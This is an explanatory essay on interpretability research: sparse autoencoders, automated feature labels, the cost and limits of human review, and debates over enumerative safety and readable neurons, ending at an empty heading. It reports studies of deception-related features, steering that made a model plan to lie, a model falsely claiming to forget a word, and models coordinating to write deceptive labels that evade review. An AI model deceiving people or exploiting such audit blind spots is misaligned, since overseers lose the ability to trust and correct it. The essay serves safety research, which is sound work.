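# From millions of automated feature explanations to conclusions about AI safety

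## Features, automated labels and the safety questions put to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers record the numbers a trained model computes and try to work out what they stand for. Their interest is partly scientific and partly about safety, because a language model's written answers may not reveal everything that shapes them. A model could have a hidden goal, which is an aim that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose, and asking the model about it is a weak test. Since 2023 researchers have built software that splits a model's internal activity into thousands, and later millions, of pieces, and a second language model then writes a short description of each piece. Researchers now know fairly well how to produce such a collection, but it is much less clear what they can conclude from it about a hidden goal.

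### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or bits of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, usually thousands of them, called an activation. Later layers use these lists to compute the model's next word. Researchers can read these numbers directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that its researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

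A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its output is a single number. Reading neurons one by one is a natural approach, but it works badly because some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic researchers describe one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees only that the language neuron is active can't tell which of the four kinds of text is present, and the neuron may well respond to other kinds that nobody has noticed.

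The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, takes as its starting point. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A space of n dimensions has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular, but far more that are nearly so. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few concepts are active at the same time. If this is right, each neuron takes part in many directions, which would explain its muddled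 behaviour. Templeton and colleagues are fairly convinced that the theory is useful but acknowledge that nobody has tested it very much.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A feature is a direction in activation space, found by a training procedure, that tends to be active for one kind of content. The procedure in most common use is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The whole set is the autoencoder's dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let x be an activation of n numbers, and let the dictionary have m features, with m much larger than n. The encoder computes

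f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by x gives every feature a score for how well the activation matches that row. The vector b_enc shifts the scores. The function σ, in the simplest case, replaces every negative score with zero. Out come m strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and vectors, over a very large number of activations, so as to make this loss small:

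loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all the strengths and weights the sum by λ.

To illustrate the penalty with invented numbers, let the activation be (3, 4) and let the dictionary contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild the activation perfectly, at a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also rebuild it perfectly, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using one feature over two. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of all features. With λ = 1, giving the third direction a strength of 4.5 produces a squared error of 0.25 and a total loss of 4.75, which is lower than the exact answer's loss of 5. Templeton and colleagues call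 this underestimation shrinkage and believe it does significant harm.

Research groups vary the training method. Templeton et al. multiply each strength by the length of its column in W_dec, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. He et al. penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions recovered at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remainder, up to 35%, is unexplained variance, which the model computes but the features do not account for.

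The dictionaries grew quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's large language models) into more than 4000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Nobody knew then whether the method would work on a commercial model. Eight months later Templeton and colleagues had three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. In June 2024 a group at OpenAI led by Leo Gao reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

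Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more specific features. The single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary becomes two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

In June 2026, He and colleagues at Alibaba published feature dictionaries for three small models of the Qwen3 family. Each dictionary has only about 16,000 or 65,000 features, but for two of the models they trained autoencoders at three places within every layer. For the smallest model, which has 28 layers, the larger dictionaries add up to roughly 5.5 million features, presumably the "millions" in the paper's title. The team leaves automated labelling to future work, so these features have identification numbers but no names.

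### From excerpts to a label to a score

A label is a short natural-language explanation of a feature, written by a language model. People could perhaps write better labels for a few hundred features, but not for millions at a reasonable cost. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source procedure for labelling features at this scale at the research group EleutherAI. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure and illustrates it with a feature related to going back.

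They first run 10 million tokens of text, mostly from the web, through the model and record where each feature is active. They then pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each for every feature. For the feature in the illustration, the excerpts contain phrases such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then writes the label. It receives the excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and an instruction to describe the common pattern concisely. Its label for this feature is prepositions and verbs of "directional movement or change", often with "a return, reversal, or shift" of position or state. This is already broader than the excerpts, which all describe going backwards.

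Scoring tests whether such a broad label is justified. A model receives the label and fresh excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature without being told where it was active. In the illustration, the excerpts include "We needed to go back", a remark on the term "regression", game species that "were driven" somewhere, a baritone's name and students entering something. The scoring model outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, predicting that the feature is active on the first three and inactive on the others. The procedure then compares such predictions with the feature's recorded activity. In the main tests, each feature gets 100 excerpts on which it is active and 100 on which it is not, so guessing scores about 0.5.

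Paulo and colleagues call this test detection. In a stricter test, which they call fuzzing, particular tokens in each excerpt are marked and a model judges whether the marks are in the right place. The older method, simulation, has a model predict the feature's strength at every token and measures how well the predictions correlate with the true strengths, which costs several times as much. Even the cheaper tests are expensive compared with labelling. The team estimates that labelling a million features costs about $200, while running detection on 100,000 of them with Llama costs $588, or nearly thirty times as much per feature.

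A feature's label can depend heavily on which excerpts are used to write it. The traditional method uses the excerpts on which the feature is most active. For one feature, this produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, with a detection score of 0.74. Excerpts from the feature's whole range of activity produced a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For another feature, the traditional method did better. It gave a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether a different sampling rule would have produced a very different one. How often labels are wrong is a separate dispute.

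Even a perfect detection score would only mean that the label predicts when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no effect on the model's output. They therefore also use steering, which means changing a feature inside the running model and seeing how the output changes. They fix the feature's strength at a chosen value at every token, leave the unexplained part of the activation as it was, and let the remaining layers run.

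Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activity occurs almost entirely on references to the bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rated about 1000 excerpts on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It judged excerpts with strong activity highly consistent with the label, while those with weak activity tended towards other landmarks. The feature is also active on Chinese, Greek and Russian descriptions of the bridge, and on photographs, although the autoencoder's training data contained no images. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its observed maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, but such high activity never occurs in ordinary use, and the researchers say that interesting effects typically require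 values outside the normal range.

### What a label can support

It matters little if the label on the bridge feature is slightly wrong. But the same dictionaries contain features with labels about lying, hiding one's strength, seizing power and making biological weapons, and people want to draw conclusions about safety from these. They tend to confuse three different claims. The first is that a mechanism exists, for instance that the model contains something capable of producing deceptive text. The second is that a mechanism caused a particular act, such as one false answer to one customer. The third is that no mechanism of a given kind exists anywhere in the model, which a developer would need to establish in order to say that the model has no hidden goal.

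Claude 3 Sonnet has several features close to "deception", including one labelled "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" in the appendix of Templeton and colleagues' study. Such a label is some evidence that the model represents the concept, which is a weak claim. Steering supports the stronger claim that the model has a direction that can push it towards deceptive text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for secrecy and discreetness at five times its maximum, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

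Templeton and colleagues write that the mere existence of features for things like lying and betrayal should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. The training text of any large model is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, so it would be more surprising if a model had no features for them. They also state that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They are more interested in when the features become active, for example whether they do so when someone asks the model about its goals.

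A feature can be active during an act without causing it. Suppose a model falsely tells a customer that a refund has gone through, and the "deception" feature is active at that moment. The label would fit if the feature contributed to the false statement, but it would fit equally well if the customer had just written "you people lied to me" and the feature was responding to that.

Templeton and colleagues showed that a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its influence on the model's answer. They gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active feature to zero in turn to measure how much the answer "Sacramento" depended on it. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most influential but ranked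 70th by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but the correlation between a feature's activity and its effect was only 0.12 over this prompt and one other. An auditor of the refund conversation would therefore have to set the "deception" feature to zero in that conversation and check whether the false statement went away.

Raising a feature can change a model's answer without showing what caused the original one. In one experiment, researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and the model falsely replied that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. They had turned up a feature that leads to honesty, which is different from removing the cause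 of the false reply.

The experiment also poses a problem for the absence claim. In a case of untruthful output, the researchers picked out a feature whose label was about inner conflict, and an auditor who searched the dictionary for "deception" would have missed it. Even if every feature with that word in its label stayed at zero throughout an audit, the model could still be deceiving people through features with other labels or features missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues think the dictionary is probably orders of magnitude short of complete.

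## How much human reviewers can check

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. If a person spent one minute on each label, reading them all would take about 567,000 hours, or about 283 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At ten seconds a label, it would take about 47 person-years. Only about 12 million of those features were active in Templeton and colleagues' sample of text, and a reviewer who skipped the others would need about 100 person-years at one minute a label.

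Each new model, layer or dictionary brings a new set of features to check. The larger dictionaries from He et al. for the smallest Qwen3 model contain 5.5 million features in total, and reviewing them at one minute each would take another 46 person-years.

### How long a check takes

One minute is a reasonable guess for how long a reviewer needs to check a label, though probably a little low. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three interpretability researchers as they judged features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The researchers saw excerpts, three AI-written labels and automated scores. They decided whether similar features split a concept arbitrarily, whether the labels fitted the excerpts and, if not, what had gone wrong. They worked for about two hours each and made 138, 167 and 168 judgements. The average time per judgement ranged from 0.47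 to 1.08 minutes, depending on the person and the type of judgement.

But some features needed several judgements, so each researcher reached a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features. That is 1.25 to 1.44 minutes per finished feature, or roughly 350 to 410 person-years for 34 million features. One of the paper's authors spent about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, preparing reference answers for 233 features with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8.

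In ten seconds, a reviewer can read a label but cannot compare it with the excerpts. The label alone also does not identify the feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a collection of labels written by people, which averaged three words, and found that 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature and 40.3% with at least nine others. A reviewer could quickly sort such labels into worrying and harmless ones, but would have to trust that they were accurate.

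Human reviewers in published research have checked far fewer features. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 150 features from one model and 192 from another. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters judged 81 features each. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 features per autoencoder. They expected to be overconfident about some features and to miss abstract patterns in others.

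### What labels cost

Writing the labels used to be expensive too. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. It estimated that its own method would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) range from about $0.0002 per label with GPT-4o mini to about $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o.

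Some newer methods spend more to get better labels. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) goes through four rounds of proposing a label, testing it on new text and revising it. This costs 34 times as much as writing a label in one go, but still only $0.006 per feature. The projected cost with the most capable models is under $0.13 per feature.

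The table applies these unit prices to 34 million features. The last row uses the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts.

| Task | Cost per feature | Cost for 34 million | Source of the unit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label written in one go, Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 | $6,800 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Label written in one go, GPT-4o | about $0.003 | about $100,000 | *Semantic Regexes* |
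| Detection score, Llama 3.1 70B | $0.006 | $200,000 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Label tested and revised, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $200,000 | *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* |
| Label tested and revised, most capable models | under $0.13 | under $4.4 million | *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* |
| One minute of an expert's time | $1.17 | $40 million | Kim and colleagues |

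Having an expert glance at every label would cost nearly 6,000 times as much as producing the cheapest labels, so the bottleneck is now judging labels rather than writing them. This cost gap will probably grow. At present, researchers have to repeat the whole labelling procedure for each new dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model to write a label directly from a feature's direction. Its main version agreed with the existing label for 56% of 1,000 test features, so it isn't yet a replacement. A better version could make labelling a new dictionary almost free, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels people have to read.

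### What random spot checks can show

Reviewers can answer some questions nearly as well by checking a random sample of labels as by checking them all. If 20% of a dictionary's labels were wrong, for example, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true figure, whether the dictionary had 16,000 features or 34 million. Checking the sample would take less than seven hours at a minute per label. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study asked for this kind of check on features that software had labelled with high confidence.

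Sampling is much worse at finding rare things. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen features, about 50 hours' work, and find no dangerous one. If a fraction p of all the features is dangerous, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the features are dangerous, which could still be about 34,000 of the 34 million.

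A hidden goal might involve far fewer features than that. If 100 of the 34 million matter, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.9% chance of containing any of them. The reviewers would have to draw about a million features to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing that many would take more than eight person-years, and the sample would contain three of the 100 on average.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a dangerous feature when they see one. If they overlooked half of the dangerous features they saw, a clean sample of 3,000 would be consistent with as many as 68,000 dangerous features in total, instead of 34,000. Most people would probably have overlooked Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas, for example.

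### Sharing the work with AI systems

One remedy is to have an AI system read every label and a person read only those it flags. If the system flagged one label in a thousand, the person would have 34,000 to read, which would take 567 hours at a minute each. The person can catch false flags, so the greater worry is dangerous features among the 99.9% of labels that nobody reads. Spot checks would help only a little. Even if a person checked 3,000 unflagged labels and found no problems, the system could still have missed about 34,000 dangerous features.

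*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how much a filter can lose, although Boltz-1 predicts the structure of molecules and is not a language model. A filter that compares independently trained dictionaries reduced the number of features that a language model had to judge, which cut the bill by 90%, from $28.76 to $2.94. The reported cost per find was $1.69 without the filter and $0.33 with it. These figures imply that the number of finds fell from about 17 to 9, so the filter lost about half of what the researchers were looking for.

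Automated scores can also help reviewers choose which labels to check. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels and compared the ratings with several scores. Fuzzing, which costs $676 per 100,000 features, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. Using a small model to compare the meaning of the label with that of the excerpts costs about $50, but the correlation was only 0.32. Deliberately misleading labels would be harder to catch. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels, and a system given only the labels has little chance of detecting the deception.

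Another approach is to have several AI systems label the same feature and trust the labels they agree on. Kim and colleagues collected labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their software cuts each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes a score that reaches 1 when every phrase belongs to a group shared by all three models. For example, if two models answered "past-tense verbs" and the third "sports results", the score would be one third.

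Agreement between the models can be misleading because they may share blind spots. It also doesn't help a reviewer find problems that lie outside the individual label. One feature in the study was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label described its feature well enough on its own. An expert noticed the gap only by reading the two sets of excerpts side by side.

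The models' consensus can also influence the human reviewer. One expert read the models' shared phrase, "missing", before looking at the excerpts, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert later saw that the excerpts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted it. The same thing happened with two more features. The two experts who studied the excerpts first did not reverse any decisions this way, so Kim and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the evidence before the consensus.

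Even if people review only the cases where AI judges disagree, there may be too many of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol decide separately whether descriptions of features were good enough. The two models disagreed on 12.9% of the descriptions of a feature's effect on the output, and on 19.6% of those that connect this effect to the text that activates the feature. If they disagreed as often across 34 million features, people would have between 4 and 7 million cases to settle, which would take roughly 37 to 56 person-years at a minute each.

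There is some evidence that AI judges can stand in for people on narrow tasks. *C²R* (2026) reports a test in which three people used labels to predict when 30 features would be active, and GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The scores computed from the human and AI predictions were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.74. The test also covered only 30 features, which is very little evidence for trusting a model to judge millions.

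Kim and colleagues tried a different way to extend human judgement. They trained a classifier on each expert's decisions and used it to label the rest of the 16,384 features. They measured quality by macro-F1, an average over the categories that penalises both missed and wrong assignments and equals 1 for a perfect result. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference answers, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The test was hard on the classifier because the tool was designed to pick ambiguous features for the experts. But the reference answers are one author's reading, and even the experts' labels were far from matching them.

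The remaining option is to have experts review only the features that a conclusion will depend on. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) select features before labelling them. They work with cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders whose features can act on several later layers. For each prompt, they measure how a feature's activity changes when they alter the text, then use gradients to estimate how much that change affects the model's answer. They keep the 50 to 800 features with the largest estimated effects, but focus on sets of 200 or fewer because they consider larger ones hard for people to understand.

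An expert who spent two minutes on each feature could read 200 in a working day, and with so few features there would be money for better evidence on each. The agent built by Liu and colleagues uses about 0.76 million tokens per feature to gather its own examples and test the feature's effects. Running it on 200 features would take about 150 million tokens, compared with 26 trillion for a dictionary of 34 million features. Experts may also want to run their own tests. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study asked to type in new text and see whether the feature became active, because the fixed excerpts left questions unanswered.

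A short list also makes it practical to have several experts read each feature, which seems necessary. The three experts in that study agreed only moderately to substantially, with Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label good. Where more than one expert had labelled a feature, majority voting changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones.

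An auditor who reads only a short list of features has to trust the method that chose them. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something in a sentence. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, 50 features per prompt recovered 30% of the model's preference for the right name, and 200 recovered 43%. For Gemma-2-2B, they recovered 34% and 55%. An expert could therefore judge all 200 features correctly and still explain only about half of a simple answer. The method also needs an answer to start from, such as the false message about a refund, and an auditor trying to show that a model has no hidden goal doesn't have one.

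## The view that a complete catalogue should come first

Random samples and short lists can miss the features behind a hidden goal. A complete list would include them, so some researchers want to identify and understand every part of a model before judging the model as a whole.

This idea, called enumerative safety, goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, but admitted that nobody knew how to show this. Being able to list every feature would help, because researchers could then make claims about all of them.

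Researchers who held this view didn't expect the catalogue to contain no features for deception, since a model can represent lies without telling any. They wanted to check that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, the pathways through which features influence one another and the output. Most of the catalogue's value for this check comes only when it is complete. For example, if a model had 1,000 features and researchers had cleared 999 of them, the last one could still represent a hidden goal.

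Later statements of the ambition are somewhat softer. In Time's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long*, Olah said in 2024 that real understanding might let researchers distinguish safe models from those that only appear safe, though this would require a lot of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the aim to scanning a person's brain instead of interviewing them. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hoped for a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and seek power. Such a check-up could be very useful and still miss something, so it is a weaker goal than enumerative safety.

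Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), as other researchers were moving to work with quicker results. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ a lot from current ones. He argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it more likely to carry over to those systems, or at least makes researchers more likely to notice before it fails.

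These are good reasons to want a complete understanding, but by 2024 and 2025 many researchers doubted that anyone could get one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model were getting different maps, and methods that had worked on tiny models were failing on real ones.

### What has to be true

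Enumerative safety assumes that a model has a finite set of parts that researchers can identify, and that each part keeps the same meaning wherever it is active. It also assumes that anything dangerous will show up in one of those parts, or in a combination that researchers know to look for.

It is hard to say how many features a model has, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, and a larger dictionary splits concepts more finely. Claude 3 Sonnet's single San Francisco feature, for example, became eleven in a larger dictionary. There is no obvious size at which the list is complete. Amodei guessed in 2025 that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Neurons are easier to count because the model's design fixes their number. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200.

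A part's meaning must be stable because auditors rely on labels based on a few dozen excerpts for text that nobody has seen yet. If the part does something else on that text, its label is falsely reassuring. Neurons looked hopeless in this respect because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

The assumption about danger is the least developed of the three. Checking parts one at a time is feasible, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. A supporter of the catalogue has to hope that the network's wiring makes most combinations irrelevant, or that dangerous combinations contain at least one part that looks suspicious by itself.

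Researchers had to choose between cataloguing neurons and cataloguing features. Neurons are easy to count but seemed to have no stable meanings, while features have clearer meanings but nobody knows how many there are. A complete catalogue would look much more achievable if neurons turned out to have stable meanings.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that they do. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop ways of probing single neurons. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He co-wrote some of the papers whose conclusions he now rejects. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

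Cammarata argues mainly against the superposition hypothesis. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the distinction he relies on. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is only one explanation of it. If that explanation is right, the things that share a neuron needn't have anything in common, and researchers have to untangle the network, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it. Cammarata thinks these things usually do have something in common and that researchers failed to see it.

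His best-known example is the neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate it before he asked what single thing they might share, and then he saw almost at once that it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

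The extra cases matter more than the V shape because a determined person can find a theme in almost any two pictures, but a wrong theme would probably fail on the pool table or the dobermann. Cammarata originally wrote that this was a V-shape neuron and not a cat-and-car neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he qualified this claim in a revision of 30 October, explaining that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

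Cammarata also takes back an example he and Olah used to introduce superposition. In *Zoom In* (2020), they described a car feature in Inception v1 that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car there so that later neurons could read it back out. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published another example of a circuit that stores a feature this way and reads it back out.

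The most convincing evidence in the essay is probably an experiment with the same model's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but applied ordinary improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. This suggests that poor learning caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original neurons.

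He then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that a small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. This suggests that networks short of neurons group related things together rather than packing unrelated things into one neuron. That makes a complete catalogue look more feasible, though a vision model probably has far fewer concepts to fit in than a language model does.

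Cammarata mostly attributes the remaining polysemanticity to a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then expands to related things. One neuron in a language model started out detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture, but someone who had watched it during training could follow each step. Cammarata also retrained the original Inception v1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, and they too had expanded to related things.

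Some apparent mixtures come from the tools. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they also involved "pr". In another case, his software made a neuron for the *Titanic* appear to have several unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, and the software missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

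### Counting readable neurons

The figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023 Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically and succeeded with about 1.7% of them by their most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that chance alone would rarely move the estimate by more than about four percentage points.

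But the two figures use different criteria. The 2023 project used the simulation test and counted a neuron as explained only if predictions of how strongly it would activate scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The new figure depends on a judgement that a neuron's main activity has one theme. A neuron that responds to some mentions of ships and not others, for reasons nobody has worked out, could meet the new criterion even though the label "ships" would predict its activation badly. The models that write the labels are also far better than they were in 2023. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must reflect real progress, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

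From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Counting poles makes the result look a little cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron that responded positively to tax law and negatively to birdsong would count as two poles with one job each. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), including Kimi K3.

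Many readers compare the 90% with the 1.7%. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi, who considers the essay solid work but the excitement overdone, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable because they involve different models, units and criteria.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on his choices. One is how weak a neuron's activity can be and still count. He describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A strict judge could say that these neurons have several meanings. Another choice is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. In the sets he has studied more closely, he says that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activity, but these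 samples are small.

### The dispute over "one meaning"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he finds the work interesting, but several of Cammarata's examples of single-meaning neurons still look polysemantic to him. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

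Cammarata replies, as he largely does in the essay, that the score isn't very important. He included one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He cares much less about where to draw the line around "one thing" than about why things share a neuron. If a neuron means two or three things, he would regard it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, quotes him as saying that whether a neuron has a single meaning is "almost the wrong question". He would rather ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

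This is a reasonable answer from somebody who wants to know how networks learn, but it helps an auditor much less. An auditor working towards enumerative safety needs to know everything a neuron responds to, and a sensible growth history doesn't provide that. Nobody who read the label "iy" would guess that the neuron also responds to "do it yourself". The connection is easy to follow afterwards, but an auditor has to know about the offshoot beforehand. Cammarata can reasonably set aside weak activity when he asks what a neuron is for, whereas an auditor first has to check that it has no effect on the output.

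Readers may also see themes that aren't there. Hyperdimensional gives an invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks like a jumble until someone suggests that Italy produces all of them. The example illustrates Cammarata's point, but it also shows how ingenious readers can be in finding a theme. One control would be to shuffle excerpts from different neurons together and see how often the same judges found one main meaning in the mixture. The figure of 70% for GPT-2 XL would be impressive if they found one in 5% of the shuffled sets, but much less so if they found one in half.

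Other reactions are hard to use as evidence. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people may remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". An observer quoted by thezvi noticed that the most excited posts came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Gao's restraint is informative because he shares the ambition. The Information also reported, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire in recent months about an acquisition or partnership. The praise may still be sincere, but it doesn't quite come from disinterested outsiders.

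### From readable neurons to a complete map

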